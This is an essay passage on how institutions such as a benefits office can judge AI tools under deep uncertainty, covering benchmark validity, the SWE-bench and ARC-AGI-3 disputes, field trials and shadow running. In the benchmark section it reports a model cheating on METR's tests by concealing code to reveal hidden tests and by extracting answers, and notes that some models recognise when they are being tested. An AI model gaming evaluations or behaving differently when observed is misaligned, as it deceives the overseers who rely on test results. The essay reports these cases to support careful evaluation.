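# How institutions can judge and use AI outputs under deep uncertainty

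## The decision an institution faces with an unfamiliar AI tool

Public institutions use AI tools to sort applications, predict demand, draft letters and sometimes carry out whole steps of a procedure. They often have to decide whether to use a tool before anyone can say reliably how well it will work for them. Judging AI outputs under deep uncertainty means learning what they can about the tool, then choosing a way to use it that will still work reasonably well if what they couldn't learn turns out to be bad. The methods come partly from software testing and field trials, partly from psychology, and partly from a branch of policy analysis used for problems like climate change and water supply.

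A hypothetical benefits office pays support to people on low incomes. Its caseworkers check some claims before paying, because some contain mistakes and a few are fraudulent. A supplier offers the office a tool that screens every incoming claim and flags the ones that look worth checking. The office can refuse the tool and keep choosing which claims to check as it does now. It can treat the flags as advice and have a caseworker review each flagged claim and decide. In that case, it also checks a random sample of unflagged claims to learn what the tool misses. Or it can let the tool decide, so that a flag alone stops the payment until the claimant sends more documents.

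Refusing the tool has drawbacks, because the office then keeps its present method, which also wrongly flags honest people and misses errors. The office may never have measured how often this happens.

### What the tool hands over

An AI output is anything an AI tool produces for an institution, such as a score, flag, forecast, text, plan or action. These outputs differ in how much still has to happen before they affect someone's life.

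| AI output | In the benefits office | What still has to happen before it affects a claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The number of claims to expect next winter | Managers set staffing by it, and waits get longer or shorter |
| Score | A number for how likely a claim is to contain an error | Someone reads the number or picks a cut-off |
| Flag | A mark that singles out a claim for checking | A caseworker opens the claim and decides |
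| Text | A draft letter asking for payslips | A caseworker sends it |
| Plan | An ordered list of steps for investigating a claim | Staff carry out the steps |
| Action | A stopped payment | Nothing |

The order is rough, and the software doesn't determine where a tool falls in it. A score becomes a flag when the office sets a cut-off, and a flag becomes an action when the office attaches an automatic stop to it, without any change to the code. The office could buy the same product for advice or for automatic decisions, and only its own procedures would differ. Advice can also become an automatic decision in effect without anyone choosing it, for instance if caseworkers have so many flags to get through that they approve them all.

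A wrong output is worse when no one can undo it. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies classify each use of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector (benefits administration is one of those listed) and the reversibility of an error. A benefits office can repay money it withheld by mistake, but it can't undo an eviction that happened because the tenant couldn't pay rent without that money. Actions are the worst case because they leave the least time to catch a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts worked on, makes this point about AI agents, which are systems that act with little human oversight.

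### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists use the term "risk" when the possible outcomes have known probabilities, as on a roulette wheel. Under ordinary uncertainty, people agree on how the system works and which quantities matter, but they have only rough estimates of those quantities, which more data would narrow.

Deep uncertainty is worse. By the definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American policy research organisation of that name, it exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on:

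1. how the system works, that is, which model describes what drives what;
2. how likely the various outcomes are;
3. how to value those outcomes.

Any one of these is enough, and the benefits office could easily have all of them. Its managers and caseworkers may disagree about how the system works, with managers thinking that flags will sharpen caseworkers' attention and caseworkers expecting everyone to stop looking at claims without a flag. The supplier may quote an error rate from another city, and nobody knows whether it applies to claimants here. The finance department and a tenants' group will probably never agree on how many delayed payments to honest people are acceptable for each overpayment recovered, and more data would not help much.

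*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) illustrates the difference between ordinary and deep uncertainty. It examines models that join the climate to the economy, where researchers disagree about both the right structure and the numbers inside it. The modellers took 100 possible structures and computed the best policy for each, averaging over the uncertain numbers within that structure. They call this uncertainty about numbers "shallow". There is no strong consensus on how probable each structure is, so they looked at how each policy did under every structure separately instead of averaging across them. The office could do something similar. It could average over a range of plausible error rates, but averaging "flags sharpen attention" with "flags dull attention" would give a middling prediction that neither the managers nor the caseworkers believe.

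Some decision theorists hold that a person can always put a probability on anything, if only by asking what odds they would accept, but the supplier and the caseworkers would still name different odds. RAND contrasts its own approach with "predict-then-act" methods, in which analysts first settle on a forecast and then choose what to do about it. That works well when the forecast is good. (RAND promotes the alternative, so its description of the older methods is not a generous one.)

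Suppose the office has used a filter for years to catch duplicate claims. The filter's rules have stayed the same, the claim form has barely changed, and staff who recheck a sample every month keep finding about the same rate of mistakes. Under the definition, this is mostly risk, and managers can budget for the mistakes. Some uncertainty remains because a new form or a new kind of fraud could make past results a poor guide to future mistakes, and managers couldn't foresee that change from the results alone.

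Now suppose that the flagging tool runs on a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, and that the supplier updates it every few months. After each update, the office's error record describes a version it no longer uses. That record may be a poor guide to the new version, because an update that improves one thing can make another worse. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. An office that received such an update might notice only that its letters were politer. It couldn't easily look up what else had changed, since developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal test results private. So the parties don't know how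 the new version works or how often it will fail, and they face the same problem again at the next update.

Many tools fall in between. If the supplier has frozen a scoring model but nobody has tried it on this office's claimants, the uncertainty about its error rate is ordinary, and a few months of carefully checked claims might resolve it. As a rule of thumb, uncertainty is deep when more records of the same sort wouldn't resolve it.

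### The tool, the people and the setting

An institution can have a frozen model with a well-measured error rate and still not understand the people who will use the model, the setting they will use it in, or how that setting will change later.

The most familiar kind of ignorance is about the tool itself. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Abilities are also "jagged", so a system may do well on expert-level science questions and then fail to count the objects in a picture. Systems that score well on tests before release don't reliably do well in real work.

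The people using a tool matter at least as much as the tool itself. Xavier argues, drawing on studies of digital government, that public bodies get the benefits of AI only when their routines, structures and culture change too. His article is a synthesis and tests nothing new, but the claim is plausible. For example, two benefits offices could use the same tool, with the same error rate, and claimants would have very different experiences if caseworkers in one office had time to read flagged claims through while managers in the other counted closed cases per day.

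The setting may also change. Parliament may change who is entitled to what, a recession may bring in claimants whose finances look nothing like those of the people in the tool's training data, and fraudsters may work out what triggers a flag. AI is part of the setting too. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to an acceleration. Xavier stresses that the OECD attaches no probabilities to them and says current evidence can't rule any of them out.

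Elliott, in *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, classifies uncertainty a little differently. He looks for it in the system's user, in the person the system's output is about, and in the surrounding physical and social environment. He also separates technical uncertainty, such as noisy or missing data, from social uncertainty, which comes from ambiguous rules, competing norms and officials' discretion. Engineers can often reduce the technical kind, but better data tends not to reduce the social kind. Elliott thinks some social uncertainty is desirable, because lawmakers leave terms vague on purpose so that judges and officials can fit them to the case.

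One of Elliott's examples is a judge in an American insurance case who asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, though the answer played no role in the outcome. When Elliott put questions from such cases to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, it tended towards literal, surface-level readings of the rules and occasionally gave different answers to the same prompt. He calls these results preliminary. Benefits offices face similar questions. Careful caseworkers can disagree about whether two people who share a flat are a couple under the rules, so there may be no correct answer against which to count the tool's errors. One objection to Elliott is that discretion also allows officials to be arbitrary, and some claimants would rather have a rigid rule than an unpredictable caseworker. But that dispute is about values, so better software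 would not resolve it.

Much of what is unknown lies outside the software, so many of the remedies do too. A non-technical measure is a safeguard or part of a plan that is not software, such as staffing, training, legal duties, appeals, budgets and fallback procedures. In the benefits office, these measures include the caseworker who reviews a flag, the hours set aside for sampled checks and the claimant's right to appeal.

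An institution uses several safeguards so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. Engineers call this defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues apply the term to layers of technical, organisational and societal safeguards, and compare it to controlling an infectious disease with vaccines, masks and hand-washing together. The layers have to be independent for this to work. If the caseworker who approved a flag also handles the appeal against it, the approval and the appeal are not independent layers.

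### The evidence dilemma

The office can't simply wait until the evidence is in, because the tools change fast and major laws typically take years to pass. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their harms, and about which safeguards work, arrives slowly. This creates what has been called the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench weak or even harmful rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier wording of the dilemma, in which waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if abilities jumped suddenly. This claim is stronger because it means some delays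 can't be made up afterwards.

The dilemma is about governments and regulation, but the benefits office faces a smaller version of it. If it requires caseworkers today to check every flag against a list of the tool's known errors, then two updates later the tool could be making different errors while staff are still checking for the old ones. If it instead runs the tool without rules until it has proof of a problem, claimants suffer from the mistakes in the meantime, and they are the people least able to cope with them.

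People who want strong evidence before strong action have a serious case. Restrictions impose burdens from the first day, while the harm they are meant to prevent may never come, or may come in a form the rules don't cover. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, give the example of encryption. The US government feared that encryption software would help criminals, so it imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that restrictions on AI would escalate. Nuclear controls could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, so a government set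 on restricting it would have to keep adding controls. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm from any source. They concede that the internet's early years were painful and that government help with security might have reduced the damage.

One argument for acting early is that the available evidence isn't a fair sample. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had happened. Some harms, such as slurs in a model's answers, are also much easier to measure than others, such as a subtle bias in how it describes people. And a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded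 in 1986. Regulators who demand a high standard of proof will tend to neglect harms that are unprecedented or hard to measure, and will delay rules that would have produced that proof. Casper and his colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

The tobacco comparison shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that they are doing so now. An opponent can answer with the example of encryption, so historical analogies probably won't settle the question. The argument about biased samples seems much stronger. It applies to the benefits office, where an honest claimant who gives up after a stopped payment may leave only a closed case in the records.

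The two camps disagree less about gathering evidence than they seem to. Casper and colleagues want regulation to first help people identify and study the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan say both sides already accept transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Their earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, treats reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal. The remaining disagreement is over costly restrictions aimed at harms that nobody has yet observed.

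This is a reason for the benefits office to treat the flags as advice and check a sample of claims, at least at first. The office learns nothing about the tool by refusing it. If it lets the tool decide, it gets records only of the claims the tool stopped and never finds out about those the tool let through. Sampled checks fill that gap, but they take up caseworkers' time, and no number of them can determine how much a late payment to an honest claimant should count.

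## What a test score shows about a tool

Suppose the supplier tells the benefits office that its flagging tool scored 95% on a well-known benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The supplier wants the office to conclude that the tool will work on its claims. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The tool scored well.
2. The test measures a certain ability.
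3. The job needs that ability.
4. Conditions at work match those of the test.
5. The tool will not change.

If they all hold, the office has good reason to expect good results. But any one of them can fail while the others hold, and the supplier's 95% figure is evidence only for the first.

### How a score depends on the marking

Even a plain number depends on choices that the testers make. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured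 time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR chose to count these attempts.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. (OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.)

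A flagging tool could also score well by using a shortcut. Suppose the supplier tests it on old claims, and some of the files contain a letter that an investigator wrote after finding a mistake. A tool that flagged every file with such a letter would get an excellent score, but it would be useless on new claims, which have no letter yet.

Scores also vary by chance, because a different set of tasks would have given a somewhat different result. Testers often don't report how much they vary. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on the fairness of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. So the office should ask the supplier how many cases the 95% is based on and what counted as a success.

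### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. A reading test in tiny print has poor construct validity because it partly measures eyesight. Similarly, a test of whether a tool "detects errors in claims" might instead measure whether the tool can guess which claims caseworkers used to find suspicious.

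*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined whether benchmarks for language models measure what they claim to. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 445 qualifying papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. Each paper introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

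These percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. A test can also be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Still, the office can't assume that someone has checked a test's validity.

Careful checking doesn't guarantee a sound test either. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real open-source software. A model gets the code and a description of a fault, and its fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests the model never sees. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after three experts reviewed each problem, and many developers used it to report progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

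OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so correct fixes failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description had left out.

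OpenAI chose these problems because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But 59.4% of the audited problems is about 82, or 16% of the 500, which is well above Epoch's estimate even if every problem outside the audit is sound.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. Every leading model it probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. Contamination raises scores while flawed tests lower them, and nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out for a given model.

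OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited that one too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts the recommendation. It estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, including some whose tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, since these benchmarks rank the models it sells. But with SWE-bench Verified it was criticizing its own work, and it published examples of the flaws that other engineers can check.

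The office should expect at least as much trouble with benefit claims. Engineers can run a program to see whether it works, but some claims, such as the two flatmates', may have no agreed answer.

### Whether the job matches the test

A test can measure one ability well even when the job requires more than that ability. In METR's (2026) study of SWE-bench Verified, four people who maintain the software behind some of its problems reviewed 296 AI-written fixes and judged whether they would accept each one into their project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the automated tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

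Reviewers are inconsistent too. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted, and METR's figure of about half allows for this. The AI models were from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each without feedback, so METR doesn't claim that they couldn't have done better.

In the benefits office, a tool might flag the right claims but give no reason that a caseworker could check or put in a letter to the claimant. It would pass a test of detection and still leave much of the job undone. Finding out whether caseworkers make good decisions with the flags takes a separate trial with real users.

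A test score can depend as much on the test conditions as on the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. Testers connect the model to the games through a harness, the software that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, both published on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories. The two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is nearly as wide when both use the maximum level, 62.7% against 98.6%. OpenAI cited the 99.9%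 score in the opening of its launch announcement.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company switched on the same two features. Without them, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings it uses in its products. ARC Prize now reports both results, but keeps the Standard harness because it allows like-for-like comparison between companies.

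I think both sides have a point, since they want to know different things. To compare suppliers, an office needs each one tested under the same conditions, but to predict its own results it needs a test with the settings it will actually use. It can't infer much about benefit claims from either ARC-AGI-3 score, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

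Amsterdam's welfare office found that test results didn't fully carry over to live cases. The city developed an algorithm called Smart Check to pick out applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. An employee then checked each one, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. The city found bias in testing and revised the algorithm, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a joint investigation by three news organisations. Some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city scrapped the system. The testing was still worthwhile because it exposed a problem before the algorithm reached any applicants. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports, one of the three organisations, that it had never run code to test whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

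Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work.

Finally, the tool may change, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that a supplier could greatly alter its performance without changing the model. If the contract requires notice only of a new model, the office could miss a change to what the surrounding software retains. The office should ask for notice of both changes, and it will still need to monitor the tool after adoption.

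### A test from the office's own claims

The office can avoid many of these problems by building its own test from past claims and keeping those claims from the supplier.

A random sample of all recent claims, with extra claims from the groups a mistake would hurt most, makes a better test than claims caseworkers have already checked. Checked claims are the easiest to use because the office knows how they turned out, but caseworkers checked them because they looked suspicious, so they would show little about how the tool handles ordinary claims. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling or stratified sampling, which means drawing separately from each group.

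The office also needs correct answers to score the tool against, and its past decisions may be wrong. Two experienced caseworkers can recheck each claim independently, without seeing the tool's output, and a third can settle disagreements. The office should record how often the first two disagree. If the tool disagrees with them no more often than they disagree with each other, the test probably can't show that it is worse than they are. Claims that careful people can't agree on belong in a separate group, since marking the tool wrong on them would be arbitrary.

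Next, staff remove anything added to the file after the tool would have seen it, such as the investigator's letter. Before running the test, they also write down which settings they will use, what counts as an error and what result would be good enough. Otherwise people who already like the tool will be tempted to choose the marking that favours it, and METR's table shows how much that choice can change the score. Staff also need to count wrong flags and missed mistakes separately, because a wrong flag can delay an honest person's money, while a missed mistake usually costs the office money.

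The supplier shouldn't see the claims or the case-by-case results, because its engineers could then adjust the tool to fit them. Bean and colleagues point out that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, recommends keeping such test sets under strict access controls. The office could run the tool on its own computers, or use a contract that forbids the supplier to store the claims or train on them. If the supplier has already received some of the office's old data, the test should use later claims.

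After the run, caseworkers should read the claims on which the tool was marked wrong, in case the answer key is mistaken. They should also reread a sample of those on which it was marked right, because an audit of failures alone, like OpenAI's first one, can't find bad answers that were marked correct.

### What a perfect result can hide

Suppose the tool makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen claims. Its true error rate could still be about 1%.

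If the true error rate is p, the tool has a probability of 1 − p of getting any one claim right. It gets n independent claims right with probability (1 − p)^n. A common way to set an upper bound is to find the error rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 claims, p is 0.0099, or about 1%, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound. When n is large, 3/n is a good approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. In an office that handles 50,000 claims a year, an error rate of 1% would mean 500 mistakes a year.

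Suppose that 15 of the 300 claims come from people with severe disabilities, for whom a late payment is especially dangerous. The tool made no errors on these claims, but with n = 15 the upper bound is about 18%. (The shortcut, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 20%.) So the tool could be getting nearly one in five of these people's claims wrong. At that error rate, the office would still have had about a 5% chance of seeing no errors among the 15. With a single error, the bound would rise to about 28%.

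The same problem affects missed mistakes. If only 10 of the 300 claims contain a real mistake and the tool catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 26%. Overall accuracy would not show this, because a tool that never flagged anything would be right on 290 of the 300 claims, or 97%.

The remedy is to test more claims from people with severe disabilities. The office needs about 300 of them to bring the bound for this group down to 1%, or 59 to bring it down to 5%. Only one claim in twenty comes from this group, so a simple random sample would need about 6,000 claims to include 300 of theirs. The office can test far fewer claims by selecting the group's claims directly from the records, as long as it corrects for their larger share when it calculates the overall error rate.

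The bound allows only for bad luck in drawing the sample. If the test claims differ from those the tool will later process, for instance after a recession, the true error rate could be well above the bound.

### What testing can still establish

Although a good score can mislead in so many ways, I think testing is still useful, because the office can learn a lot from a test without treating the score as a prediction.

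A failed test is often enough reason to reject a tool. If a tool wrongly flags 30 of 300 honest claims drawn at random, its true rate of wrong flags on such claims is probably between 7% and 14%. The office can reject it on that evidence before it affects any claimants. But sometimes the fault lies partly or wholly with the test. The harness accounted for part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, and some correct fixes failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The office should therefore check that the tool is at fault before rejecting it, which caseworkers can do fairly quickly by reading the 30 wrong flags.

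Comparisons between tools also tend to hold up better than absolute scores, because a badly written question or a wrong answer key will often lower both tools' scores. Even after finding that maintainers would reject half of the passing fixes, METR doesn't say that people should stop using benchmarks to compare models. But the tools have to be tested under the same conditions. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later explained that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra is still far ahead, with 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%.

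When the office compares two tools on its own claims, it can ignore every claim on which both are right or both are wrong. Suppose this leaves 25 of the 300 claims, and one tool is right on 20 of them and the other on 5. If the tools were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4 times in 1,000. A split of 14 to 11 could easily happen by chance. The office should also compare the tools with its present method in this way, which it can do because its records show which of these claims caseworkers chose to check.

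Repeating the test after an update shows whether the tool has changed. Because the claims and the answer key stay the same, even a flawed test can reveal errors that the old version didn't make. Some models give different answers to the same input, so the office should run the test more than once before the update to learn how much the results normally vary. It should also keep some claims in reserve, in case the supplier learns too much about those already used, and drop any claim whose correct answer has changed because Parliament changed the rules.

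## What a trial with real users shows

Even if the flagging tool passes the office's own test, caseworkers still make the decisions. They read a flag, decide whether to believe it, and have perhaps ten minutes to act on it. So the office needs to evaluate the tool together with the people who use it and the procedure they follow. A field trial does this with real users and real cases. Several research teams have run such trials or similar ones. In some, people with an AI tool did much worse than the tool alone, while in others the combination worked well enough for institutions to adopt it.

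### How people lost the right answer

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Andrew Bean also led the review of benchmarks described earlier.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants handled up to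 two scenarios each, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the models got the whole scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing a course of action but worse at identifying conditions, with the control group's odds of naming a relevant one 1.76 times higher.

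The researchers also searched the conversations to see how often a relevant condition came up, which shows where it got lost:

| Model | Named by the model alone | Mentioned in the conversation | Named by the participant at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Information was first lost when participants described their symptoms to the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, though in 7 of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues think medical chatbots will need the same skill. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar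 words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Information was also lost between the models' suggestions and the participants' answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one remarked that it "seemed pretty confident".

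Tests without real users would not have shown this. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their results were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult.

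The participants were imagining that they were ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse.

The benefits office faces a milder version of the problem. The flagging tool receives each claim directly from the office's records, so nobody has to describe the claim, which mostly prevents the first loss. The second loss can still happen, because a caseworker may dismiss a correct flag or accept a wrong one. If the office gave claimants a chatbot to ask about their entitlements, it would have to expect both losses.

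### A result too rare to measure

Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also help beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from mid-2025. All participants had four hours of training in using the models, then worked on a set of tasks over eight weeks without human guidance.

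The primary outcome, the one result the researchers committed to in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to the models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the success rate with the models could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. People with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. An analysis that pooled the tasks, which the researchers devised after the trial, estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but its range of uncertainty included no effect. They conclude that the models probably gave a modest benefit. The benefits office can learn from this to choose an outcome that happens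 often enough to compare the groups.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A much larger trial supported adoption. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested a procedure in which software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, two read those with high scores, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or the standard one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

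The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Counting the cancers found at screening would have been quicker, but some of those might never have harmed the patient.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software (82 in total) and 1.76 without it (93). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this 12% reduction could be due to chance. But the researchers had designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of the interval was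 just inside the 20% margin, and the same data would have failed with a margin of 15%.

The trial is therefore good evidence that the software didn't make screening much worse, and the software cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. It may also have improved screening. Screening with the software caught 80.5% of the cancers that came to light by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% without it, and the false alarm rate was the same.

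The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, a difference of 76. But the software group had only 11 fewer cancers found afterwards. Some of the other roughly 65 might have appeared after the two years, and some might never have appeared. The expert panel takes a favourable view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes.

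One likely reason MASAI went so much better than the medical chatbots is that the software received the image itself, so nobody had to describe anything in words. The users were also specialists, and the procedure specified what had to happen at each score. A hospital that used the same software to replace both radiologists couldn't cite MASAI in support, because the trial tested the software together with those users and that procedure.

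The researchers also checked for harm before the trial ended. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without. This was enough to show that detection hadn't fallen. Many Swedish regions have since started using AI in screening.

### Running a tool in the shadows

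The benefits office can learn a good deal by shadow running the tool before using its flags. This means running it on live cases without letting the outputs affect them, so that staff can compare the outputs with what happened.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) did something close to this with AIFS, a forecasting model trained on past weather. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) explains that the centre ran AIFS four times a day from October 2023 while its physics-based model continued to produce the official forecasts. Anyone could download the AIFS forecasts, so this wasn't pure shadow running. The early version predicted light rain too often and heavy rain too rarely, and its raw output sometimes contained negative amounts of rain. The developers corrected much of this in a new version,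 which became operational in February 2025. Six months later they had to replace that version because of another problem with its rainfall forecasts.

According to ECMWF (2025), AIFS beats physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. The centre still runs both and calls them complementary. It publishes scorecards that compare them and a list of known faults for each. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, by Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, reports that AIFS predicted a roughly once-in-a-century snowfall on the American Gulf Coast four days ahead. AIFS is still weak at predicting small-scale extreme weather.

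The US National Hurricane Center also uses AI models alongside older ones. A senior forecaster there told the news agency AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). Specialists decide which models to trust for a given storm and blend them.

Weather suits shadow running unusually well. A forecast doesn't change the weather, and within days everyone knows whether it rained. A benefits office may never find out whether a claim contained a mistake unless someone checks it. So it needs an extra step:

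1. The tool receives each new claim at the point where it would in normal use, and the system stores the flag where caseworkers can't see it.
2. Caseworkers choose which claims to check in their usual way.
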